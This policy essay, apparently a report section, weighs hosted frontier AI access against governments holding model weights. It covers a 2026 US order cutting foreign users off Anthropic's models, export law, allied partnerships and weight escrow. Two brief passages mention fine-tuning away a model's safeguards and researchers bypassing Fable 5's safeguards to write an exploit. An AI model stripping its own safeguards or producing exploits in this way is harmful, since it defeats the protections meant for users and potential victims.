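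Not every government would want to keep a fixed version of a model. The Lowy Institute compares frontier models to the F-35 fighter, which Australia can use fully only with continual software updates. It warns that a state could negotiate perfect access to one model and find within six months that the important capability had moved to a successor. A cyber defence agency would probably rather have the successor. Officials who use a model to help decide who receives treatment or benefits have more reason to want a fixed version, because they need to explain why two similar cases had different outcomes.

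### Privacy and the host's rules

A government's questions, taken together, can reveal which weaknesses it has found in its own systems and what it plans to concede in a negotiation. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a June 2026 workshop from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, describes a possible future in which frontier models pull far ahead of downloadable ones. In that future, reliance on American systems could give the United States "unprecedented insight" as well as leverage.

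Users can also find it hard to control where their data is processed. Google Cloud stored a fine-tuned model in the region its customer chose, but during training it could move the computation to other American or European regions without the customer noticing. None of this matters much for drafting public letters, but it may rule out ordinary hosted access for defence or diplomacy. Contracts can limit data storage and location, and a ministry can keep its most sensitive work on a local model, but technical methods for protecting queries are less mature.

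The host also decides what each customer may do, as with the two tiers for cyber defenders in OpenAI's *Changelog*. When OpenAI announced the retirement of an earlier cyber model in November 2026, it listed the replacement as "The most capable cyber model available to you", so two customers losing the same model may receive different ones. Hosts change smaller rules too, as when Anthropic removed the settings that let customers make a model's answers more or less varied in October 2026. A user of Google's service reported in *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"* that Google was refusing new projects access to the model months before its published shutdown date.

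A state that holds the weights sets such rules itself. It can also fine-tune away the model's safeguards, and Casper and colleagues note that training on a small number of harmful examples can remove nearly all of them. Most officials will rarely get a refusal that matters, but a poisons centre asking about lethal doses or a police unit studying extremist material might get them every day. Vetted access would solve much of their problem if the contract named the permitted tasks and gave the state a way to appeal.

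### Working offline and building skill

A user of a hosted model depends on a connection that can be cut. A broken cable might interrupt access for hours or days, and an order from the host's government could do so for much longer. An interruption would inconvenience a ministry that uses the model to draft reports, but it would be a serious failure for hospitals that have reorganised their work around the model and no longer have staff to do it by hand. Song and colleagues generally favour access over ownership, but they still want a domestic fallback for such services. A weaker model on local machines would often be enough.

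The loss of local skill is slower and harder to measure. Song and colleagues warn of "taker dependence", in which a state adopts a foreign system whole and has little ability to modify, audit or govern it. Engineers learn a great deal by running and retraining models themselves, and they learn little of this through a chat window. However, they can learn most of it on downloadable models, so they don't need frontier weights to build the skill. Holding those weights wouldn't create the skill either. According to Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, many national AI projects already lack clear funding and technical expertise.

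### What the user gets in return

The clearest benefit of hosted access is getting newer models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. A state with its own copy of Fable 5 would have been two versions behind by November unless Anthropic kept sending new copies. Hosted customers could switch to each new version by changing a line in their software and testing the result.

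The host also handles repairs. If someone discovers a way around a model's safeguards, the host can change its filters for all customers at once, while each holder of a copy would have to install the repair itself. But the host can change the model's behaviour just as quickly when a customer does not want the change.

Hosted users pay for what they use instead of buying chips in advance and leaving them idle at night. They also do not have to guard the weights, which may be the largest saving because the necessary security staff are so scarce.

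### Do most users need the weights?

Song and colleagues argue that owning a model matters less than how a country governs, adapts and applies it. On this view, most users never need the weights. An official who wants to translate a letter, summarise a consultation or check a program for flaws needs good answers at an acceptable price, and holding the weights would not improve the answers.

The argument also holds fairly well for more demanding users. Every loss described so far has at least a partial remedy that leaves the frontier weights with the host, through a better contract, supervised inspection or a weaker model kept at home. The hard cases are uses that require both the best model and full control over it. One example is a military unit that must work cut off from all networks, with secrets it cannot show even to an ally. Such uses make up a small part of what a government does.

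The weaker point is the assumption that hosts will provide and keep providing these remedies. The last customers with services built on OpenAI's fine-tuning lost the ability to train new versions eight months after the first announcement. GPT-4o's users got half the notice that OpenAI promises in its policy. Large states can write stronger terms into a contract, but Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance doubts that countries have much leverage to secure access unless they have something the United States wants, such as valuable data or cheap energy. For countries without that leverage, the practical case for having some models of their own is stronger than the technical case.

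### A health ministry with four requirements

Suppose a health ministry wants an AI assistant for its clinics. The assistant must work well in a national language that few models handle properly. The ministry wants to check it for hidden behaviour, such as a bias towards one foreign drug maker. Doctors want to keep the same version for five years so they can learn its faults. The assistant must also keep working when the network fails.

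| Requirement | Chat access | Interface with hosted fine-tuning | In-country deployment | Held weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on the national language | No; staff can only add instructions and documents | Partly, through an adapter, on models the host allows customers to tune | As the contract allows; the developer could do deeper training | Yes, given enough text, chips and skilled staff |
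| Check for hidden behaviour | Test questions by hand | Thousands of automated test questions; raw-text methods if the host permits them | The same, and possibly a secure room for the ministry's inspectors | Any test of the model, but no training data unless the developer supplies it |
| Keep one version for five years | No | No; probably two to four forced changes, with new fine-tuning each time | Yes, if the contract reserves machines for that version | Yes, as long as working hardware is available |
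| Work through a network failure | No | No | Through a break in international links, if the site can run without the developer's systems abroad | Yes, at clinics with their own machines |

Holding the weights comes closest to meeting all four requirements, but a developer is unlikely to give a health ministry its best model. In practice, the ministry would hold a downloadable model, tune it on the national language and install it in the larger hospitals. That model could handle routine questions and keep the service going during a failure. For difficult cases, clinics with a connection could consult a hosted frontier model, preferably one running inside the country.

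The ministry would still have to accept changes to the hosted model every year or two. It could have doctors write several hundred test cases in the national language, including some that compare rival drug makers' products, and run them on each new version before any clinic uses it. These comparisons might reveal a simple bias towards one company's drugs but could miss one that appeared only under unusual conditions, so the ministry should also ask the developer to let inspectors examine the training data.

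## What happened when the United States cut off foreign users in June 2026?

For nearly three weeks in June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to its most advanced public model because the US government had ordered the company to keep foreigners off it. The machines and the connection still worked.

### The episode by date

Foreign access was growing at the start of June. On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing, its programme for vetted cyber defenders, to organisations in more than 15 countries. It was also negotiating with the European Union. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that the company met the European Commission in San Francisco on 29 May and invited it to arrange access to Mythos Preview, the April version of the model, for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA did not yet have access, and Agence Europe's *Anthropic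 offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites a source who said the two sides were still working out how to guarantee "secure access" at the European end.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived three days later, on 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could provide access only with a government licence. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for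 everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept running.

A second letter followed on 26 June. It let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to the text quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. French engineers could therefore use Mythos 5 if they worked for an approved American power company, but not if they worked for a French one. Fable 5 remained unavailable until a third letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models.

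| Users | Model | Access lost | Access regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general public, in all countries | Fable 5 | 12 June | 1 July |
| Approved American organisations | Mythos 5 | 12 June | After approval on 26 June |
| Other Glasswing partners, American and foreign | Mythos 5 | 12 June, if they already had it | No date announced by 30 June |

The last group, Anthropic's other domestic and international partners, was still waiting for access after the legal bar ended. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on admitting them.

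The practical damage was probably modest, because few businesses can have built much on Fable 5 in three days, and they could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, the model they had been using the week before. *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (Kohli, 2026), an Indian opinion piece, seems to overstate the harm when it says that businesses had built their workflows on a model that disappeared overnight. It is more worrying that, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, businesses and governments in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. The same order would have done far more harm if it had cut off a model that hospitals had relied on for a year.

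### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, for 26 June. At the government's request, it instead released the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The partners appear to have all been American companies, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). OpenAI objected that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

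The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that the government cleared the model for wide release on 8 July. Foreign customers had waited twelve days for a model they had never had, a much milder loss than a shutdown. But this time the government had delayed their access without issuing an order that a customer could challenge in court.

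### Why remote use had not counted as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs American controls on exports with both civilian and military uses. It normally publishes rules that list the controlled items and destinations. It can instead send one company a private "is-informed" letter requiring a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement applies at once, with no public consultation. Commerce had often used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, but it had never used one to cover every foreigner in the world.

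Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. The first is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation meant to keep American products from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, a purpose that fits poorly with cutting off users such as a Canadian hospital.

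*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things Commerce could have been controlling: the model's weights, its dangerous outputs and access to the running model. The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But hosted customers never receive them, so a control on weights would have affected only Anthropic's foreign staff. Some outputs might qualify if they contained information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. The letter cut off access, which is the hardest of the three to fit under export law.

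The Commerce Department's own past advice weakens its case that export controls cover remote use. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, its Bureau of Industry and Security told companies that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives neither the source code nor the underlying technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that existing law does not cover it.

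Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's one serious counter-argument, that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology because of distillation. The essay replies that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with effort, yet the regulations exclude finished programs from the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States. The comparison is good, although distillation has worked on a far larger scale than the essay's word "laborious" suggests.

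Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce dropped the licence requirement a week later. That restored the service but did not settle whether a foreigner's question to an American model is an export.

### The earlier rule on weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had taken almost the opposite approach with its AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy advanced chips without a licence, and most other countries faced national quotas on computing power, according to Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025). Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models* lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany and Japan among the allies. The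 third group was countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia.

The rule also controlled weights for the first time. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, exporters would have needed authorisation to send a broad set of countries the weights of any closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could use an exception unless they were exporting to a country under an arms embargo. Open-weight models were exempt.

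The rule controlled the weights but not use of the models, so a state in the middle group could probably have kept using a hosted model even if it had no prospect of getting a copy. Hosting would then have been the natural way for most of the world to get access. The June letter restricted hosted access even though no weights had left Anthropic's control.

The rule never had much effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally removed most of it, including the category for weights, in November 2026.

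### The stated reason

The government acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

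Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it has some support from the government side. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved came to regard the document behind the alarm as misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. CEPA, a policy institute, says that the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

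Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision in Congress in July. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that CAISI was the part of Commerce that made such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

The worry about models of this class was reasonable, since Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled people, but the finding that set off the order looks weak. This has encouraged other explanations, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions two. One is that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecoms company a powerful version of the model without White House permission. The other is that the order was part of the administration's feud with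 Anthropic over the limits the company wanted on military use of its models. The public evidence does not establish either.

Users worldwide also got back a slightly more restrictive product. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

### How allies reacted

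French politicians from opposing parties took the order as a warning. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, collected their statements. Bruno Retailleau, on the right, said that a nation dependent on others for technology can be unplugged overnight, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." A European Commission spokesman said the episode showed the need for more technological sovereignty. Some governments and firms considered open-weight models more seriously, and the G7 countries discussed access for "trusted partners".

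Christakis objected that the order sorted people by nationality instead of by the danger they posed, so it covered a French or British defender of a hospital network but not an American criminal. He also criticised those who said Europe was better off without such models, because European banks and hospitals need them to find their own security flaws before attackers do.

### The rules since June

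An executive order issued on 2 June, ten days before the letter, is still the basis of American policy on releasing frontier models. It asks developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, and to agree with officials on "trusted partners" who may use them early. The order describes both steps as voluntary and says it does not create a licensing requirement.

Officials have gained a say over who gets early access. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a July CNBC report that the partner lists for Glasswing and for OpenAI's Daybreak now need government approval. CNBC relied on two unnamed sources, and the White House says participation is voluntary. The administration reportedly completed the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The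 Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In it, Adam Conner calls the result licensing without any authority from Congress. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said it was unknown whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A foreign cyber agency that wants the next Mythos on its release day therefore cannot check whether it is eligible.

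Commerce has been much more explicit about chips. Under a rule in force since 19 November, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that existing data centres with such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying buyers and users headquartered in the United States. A Brazilian ministry that wanted a frontier model hosted in Brazil might therefore find it easier to have an American company run the site than to buy the chips itself.

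### An accident, or a power that will be used again?

Christakis makes the best case that the cut-off was an accident of domestic policy. The government reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, including Americans, but it had no obvious legal way to force this. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, the Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production, and no agency can recall AI software the way regulators recall a drug. Export controls were available immediately, and they apply only to foreigners. On this account, the order mentioned foreigners because it relied on export controls, and nobody in Washington set out to punish an ally. The quick reversal supports this account, as does Anthropic's release of two newer versions of Fable since then.

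Woodward and Rogoyski conclude instead that access to frontier models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days, without regard to alliances. Kessler's testimony, reported by S&P Global (2026), supports them. He said that an is-informed letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Asked what would happen if the next developer did not cooperate, he replied that BIS could restrict the spread of that developer's models, and that the companies now knew this. The GPT-5.6 delay also suggests that Anthropic was not a special case, as Lee (2026) observed at the time in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*.

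Christakis is probably right about the motive, but the second reading is the safer basis for planning because a user state has to prepare for what the American government can do. An accidental cut-off stops a ministry's work just as a deliberate one would, and the ministry has even less chance of preventing it because its own government is not part of the dispute. The record so far points to short interruptions and late access to the newest models, rather than the permanent loss of a service. That record may be incomplete, since is-informed letters are confidential and the public learned of this one only because Anthropic announced it.

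A later cut-off could also last longer. In June, Americans lost Fable 5 too, which gave the government a strong reason to settle quickly. With Mythos 5, however, the government was able to restore access to a list of American organisations from 26 June while foreign ones waited. Developers are now verifying the identities of more of their users, partly to keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals. As they get better at telling Americans from foreigners, the government could cut off foreigners with less disruption to Americans, and would have less reason to restore access quickly.

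## Could allied governments host models and guarantee access?

An American ally that fears another cut-off could try to join the project that runs the models as a partner, with rights agreed in advance, or it could remain a customer and ask Washington to promise continued access. Researchers have worked out the partnership option in some detail, but governments have mostly discussed promises and have put very little in writing.

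### Belfield's allied partnership

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed that the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western AI companies jointly buy a very large cluster of chips, train a frontier model on it and share its use. The allies would include Britain, some EU states, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The main reason for a joint project is cost. Based on 2024 trends, Belfield expected that by 2030 a training run might need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

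The project would start with a pilot. Members would commit in advance to buying the next generation of AI chips, because other buyers would already have ordered the current one. They would train one model, then decide with each generation whether to pay for a bigger one. If the pilot went well, chipmakers could sell their best chips to the partnership first, and private developers would gradually move their largest training runs into it.

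Belfield expects the US government to make decisions and consult the other members, since he thinks consensus, simple majority and votes weighted by contribution all risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. A member that disagreed could complain or leave. If it left, it would probably lose much of what it had paid for, because the chips would be in the United States, guarded by the American national security community. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which a country's contribution helps determine how much technology it receives and how early.

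Allies also have a historical reason to want firm terms. As Belfield notes, Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and the United States denied them the bomb after the war.

### One central model or licensed copies

Belfield describes two ways for members to use the finished model. With central access, the partnership runs the model and users in every member state connect to it through a programming interface. With licensed copies, the partnership sends the weights to an approved company or public agency in each member state, which can fine-tune the model and serve it to domestic users.

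Belfield compares licensed copies to a uranium enrichment plant that ships fuel to power stations under international inspection. The comparison makes licensed copies look safer than they are. Inspectors can detect stolen nuclear fuel because some is missing, but a licensed body that leaks a model still has its copy. Power-station fuel also needs much more enrichment before it could be used in a bomb, while stolen weights are ready to run. Belfield wants inspectors to watch for copying and dangerous fine-tuning, but they would have to monitor staff and network connections instead of counting stock.

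Licensed copies also multiply the risk of a leak, as separate national sites would. If each site has the same illustrative 2 per cent risk of a leak each year, the risk of at least one leak over five years is 10 per cent with one site and 64 per cent with ten. Central access is therefore much more secure, but it gives states much less independence than licensed copies would.

| | Central access | Licensed copies |
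|---|---|---|
| An attacker breaks into one member's systems | The attacker may get that member's login and queries | The attacker may get the whole model |
| Washington cuts off one member | The service stops at once | The member's copy still runs, but updates stop |
| Who can read a ministry's queries | The partnership, on American soil | The licensed body at home |
| Who controls fine-tuning | The partnership | The licensed body, under supervision |

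A licensed copy would protect a hospital service much better than it would protect a cyber defence agency, because the hospital service could carry on with last year's model, while the agency needs one as good as its attackers have.

The partnership could compromise by licensing only two or three members with strong security, which would then serve their neighbours. With three sites in all, the yearly risk in the same example would be about 6 per cent. If the United States cut off a small ally, that ally could turn to Britain, for example, provided the American licence allowed Britain to keep serving it.

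Belfield ranks his own proposal below private and national projects for feasibility, and below a national project for security. American companies have also kept paying for frontier training without such a partnership, so Washington needs its allies' money less than he expected.

### The G7's "trusted partners"

The closest thing to an allied access scheme was an idea discussed in June 2026, a few days after the US order that cut off foreign users. It would exempt a limited number of trusted partners, which could be countries or companies, from the ban. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) cites diplomats at the summit in Evian, France, who said delegates had raised the idea with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary.

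The Europeans pushed hard for it. According to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026), the French president led the talks and discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The University of Toronto's G7 Research Group notes that the heads of AI companies joined a G7 working session for the first time, with access to frontier models on the agenda. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on his way to the G7 that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI".

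Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that European use of the best models was in both Europe's and America's interest because "our financial systems are interconnected", according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). A European bank that cannot find its own security flaws endangers the American banks it trades with. This argument supports access for cyber defence better than access for general use, since American banks gain little when European ministries use the models to draft letters faster.

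The summit ended with the scheme still under discussion. In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the risks and opportunities of frontier AI, and a group of cyber experts to share more information. They did not mention trusted partners or access to models, and their call on all countries "to avoid arbitrary export restrictions" appeared in a passage about energy. Commerce lifted its licence requirement 13 days later, which removed the immediate reason for an exemption, and no agreed scheme appears to have followed.

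The US government's "trusted partner" list covers only early access to new models. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as perhaps one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, but it would not assure a foreign government that a model will still be available next year.

Even Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models before release, has had its access interrupted. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to put new models through American review before the institute tested them. Sixteen days after that report, the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had changed its mind, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Britain regained its early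 access, but nothing in the episode suggests that it had a right to that access.

### Export promotion, Pax Silica and statements of intent

The US government also wants other countries to buy American AI. Under the American AI Exports Program, it selects packages of technology and helps to sell them abroad. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, this help includes a website for foreign buyers and support from American diplomats and trade officers. These measures make buying easier, but a buyer that wanted assurance of continued service would need a separate commitment.

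Brookings, an American research institute, argues that the June order damaged this sales effort by "blindsiding allies and key trade partners". It calls for managed interdependence, in which countries accept that none can build every part of AI alone and agree on how to rely on one another.

Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, might seem a natural forum for such an agreement. According to Brookings, 24 governments back the initiative's declaration on resilient supply chains. In November 2026 a smaller group signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. *India, US,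 Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (PTI, 2026) reports that they agreed to treat supply-chain protection as a shared endeavour. *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the agreement provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

The declaration is thus about keeping technology inside the group and does not guarantee each member a supply of it. It could still help indirectly, because Washington would find it easier to approve a licensed copy in a country whose security rules it had already examined. But no EU member signed, nor did Canada or Taiwan.

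Britain and Norway came closer to addressing hosting on 12 November 2026. Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026) reports plans to explore joint work on computing infrastructure and model safety testing. The official text, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is more modest. In it, the ministers undertook to explore "secure and resilient commercial hosting of national compute assets and public workloads". The text does not mention frontier weights, and the phrase could mean running ordinary government software in a secure Norwegian data centre. The two countries' AI bodies will share good practice on testing, but the statement does not commit them to test models together.

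The statement creates no rights or obligations, though Norway says the two sides aim to follow it with a memorandum of understanding. Britain and Canada went slightly further on testing in October, when they agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). These agreements may build the skills that a secure host would need, but they cannot guarantee access to frontier models because none of the three governments controls one.

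### What could make a promise of access hold?

A promise from the US government would be worth more if breaking it had bad consequences for the United States, or if the ally still had something useful afterwards. A written agreement could include several kinds of protection.

| Protection | Who could break it | Cost to whoever broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria for restricting access | The US government, by changing the rule or sending a company a private letter | Public criticism, and possibly a lawsuit from the company or its customers |
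| Notice period | The US government, by declaring an emergency; the developer, by closing a model early | Little for the government; damages for the developer, if the contract provides for them |
| Reserved capacity | The developer, during a shortage; the US government, by putting its own orders first | Damages for the developer; a loss of trust for the government |
| Weights in escrow | The US government, by stopping new deposits; the trustees, by refusing to release the key | The ally may still get the last version deposited, which nobody can recall |
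| Dependence on each other's supply chains | Either government | Slower chip production for the United States; lost sales and strained defence ties for the ally |

If Washington published its criteria for cutting off access, an ally would know what might lead to a cut-off, such as a model passing a stated test of its ability to attack networks. The ally could then prepare, and could object if Washington acted for some other reason. But a new administration could repeal the criteria. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that a week before the Biden administration's rule on chips and weights was due to take effect, the next administration was planning to repeal it.

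A notice period would give a ministry time to move its work to another model. Commerce can give notice when it chooses to, as it did when it gave existing data centres 90 days to comply with its November rule on chips. But it would be unlikely to wait that long if it believed a model was helping attackers. Any realistic agreement would have an emergency exception, and the June order would probably have fallen under it.

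A guarantee limited to older models might be easier to keep. In June the US government cut off a model that was three days old but left its predecessors running. A promise to keep supplying any model that had been on sale for six months would do little harm to US security, since rivals would often have caught up by then. It would protect hospitals and tax offices, which suffer most from a sudden stop, but not a cyber agency that needs the newest model.

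An ally can guard against shortages by reserving capacity. It pays for a fixed number of machines whether it uses them or not, and the developer is not allowed to give them to another customer. The US government could still take priority over the ally. Belfield explains that the Defense Production Act lets it require companies to complete government orders before any others.

**Escrow** would leave the ally with the most if the service were cut off. Software suppliers sometimes deposit their source code with a neutral agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt. A developer could similarly encrypt a copy of its weights, store the file in a neutral country and divide the key among trustees. Suppose there are five trustees and any three can reconstruct the key. If the United States appoints two, the ally two and a neutral state one, neither the United States nor the ally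 can force or block a release alone. Anyone who stole the file would also need three parts of the key to decrypt it. The agreement might call for release once the service had been off for 30 days, unless the ally had caused the interruption by breaking the terms.

Escrow has a serious flaw for the states that need it most. Once the trustees release the key, the ally must guard and run the model itself, and a state that could do that safely might have qualified for a licensed copy. The agreement could name another ally's secure site as the recipient, which would solve the security problem but make the state dependent on that ally. Washington could also forbid further deposits at the start of a dispute, so that the copy in escrow slowly went out of date. It would have little reason to agree to escrow for an ally it did not trust with the weights. Nobody appears to have tried escrow with a frontier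 model.

Allies could use their role in chip supply chains to deter the United States from cutting off access. Belfield points out that the United States depends on TSMC in Taiwan for its most advanced chips, on ASML in the Netherlands for machines to make them, and on companies in Japan and South Korea. Those countries could threaten to withhold supplies, or put them into a joint project of their own. But a developer can switch off a customer in minutes, while halting deliveries of chipmaking machines would take months or years to slow American data centres. Belfield also doubts how far East Asian allies could go, because they rely on the United States for defence against China. The threat might discourage a long cut-off of the whole group, but it would do little for a single small state that makes nothing the United States needs.

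### Why Europe built Galileo when it already had GPS

Satellite navigation has already tested American assurances. The United States runs GPS, a military system, and lets civilians everywhere use it for free. Until President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000, it deliberately degraded the civilian signal, so that a receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. In 2007 the government announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to do this.

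European governments still paid for a second system, Galileo. EU ministers approved it in March 2002, nearly two years after the GPS signal improved and despite objections from the Pentagon. It began service in December 2016 and had cost roughly €10 billion by 2020. Some of its supporters mainly wanted work for European industry. But even with the better signal, the United States still controlled GPS. Its armed forces could deny the signal to a region in wartime, and Europe was coming to depend on GPS for aircraft, shipping and the clocks that synchronize power and telephone networks.

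Galileo has been useful even though the United States has not cut its allies off from GPS. Many receivers use both systems, and when a fault disabled Galileo for about six days in July 2019, they kept working with GPS. But Britain, which had helped pay for Galileo, lost access to its encrypted service for governments when it left the EU. It then considered building its own system, but gave up the idea in 2020. A member of Belfield's partnership could similarly lose access if it fell out with the others.

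Dependence on a hosted model is riskier than dependence on GPS. A navigation receiver only receives signals, so the operator learns nothing about its user and cannot easily refuse one ministry while serving a neighboring one. A model's host can learn about its users and refuse service to any one of them. But a rival to a frontier model is much harder to build than a rival to GPS. Satellite navigation improves slowly, so Galileo could still match GPS after more than 14 years of work. An AI project that took even two years to copy today's best model would finish several versions behind. Galileo's example therefore supports paying for a reserve that an ally controls, but it is weaker support for trying to match the American frontier.

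### Leicht's case for negotiated imports

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, draws a similar conclusion in *Import Imperatives*. He argues that middle powers, states with significant economies but no frontier developer, should buy frontier AI instead of trying to build it. They are too far behind in chips, energy and capital, and the frontier moves while they try to catch up. He thinks the worst outcome is a half-successful national developer, because a government will keep hoping it succeeds and may force its own ministries and firms to use a weaker product.

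He does not think ordinary subscriptions are good enough either, because young companies keep changing their prices and products. Governments should negotiate framework agreements with the big developers. Each agreement would cover the government's own purchases and set minimum terms for contracts with the country's businesses.

Leicht distinguishes three risks and proposes remedies for each. If a supplier raises its prices, the buyer needs software that works with several models, so that it can switch. If a supplier cuts back the service because it wants the chips for something else, the buyer needs several suppliers in different places, since it cannot stockpile answers as it would oil. If the buyer is cut off completely, it needs secure domestic machines for national security work, under a suitable contract with a developer, and access to a somewhat weaker developer in a friendly country.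 He suggests that European allies could keep France's Mistral in business for this purpose.

Leicht also co-wrote a plan for promoting American AI exports to allies, and he says he wants America to remain the world's preferred supplier. His remedies do not depend much on that preference, because a state that distrusted Washington would want several suppliers and a fallback even more.

Leicht is less convincing on the chance of a cut-off, which he calls a nuclear option that would ruin the exporter's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. The June order is the closest thing to a test. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that some foreign governments began to doubt whether they could depend on the United States, but Anthropic was serving foreign customers again within three weeks. This short cut-off did much less damage than Leicht's comparison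 suggests, so a government may be more willing to risk another.

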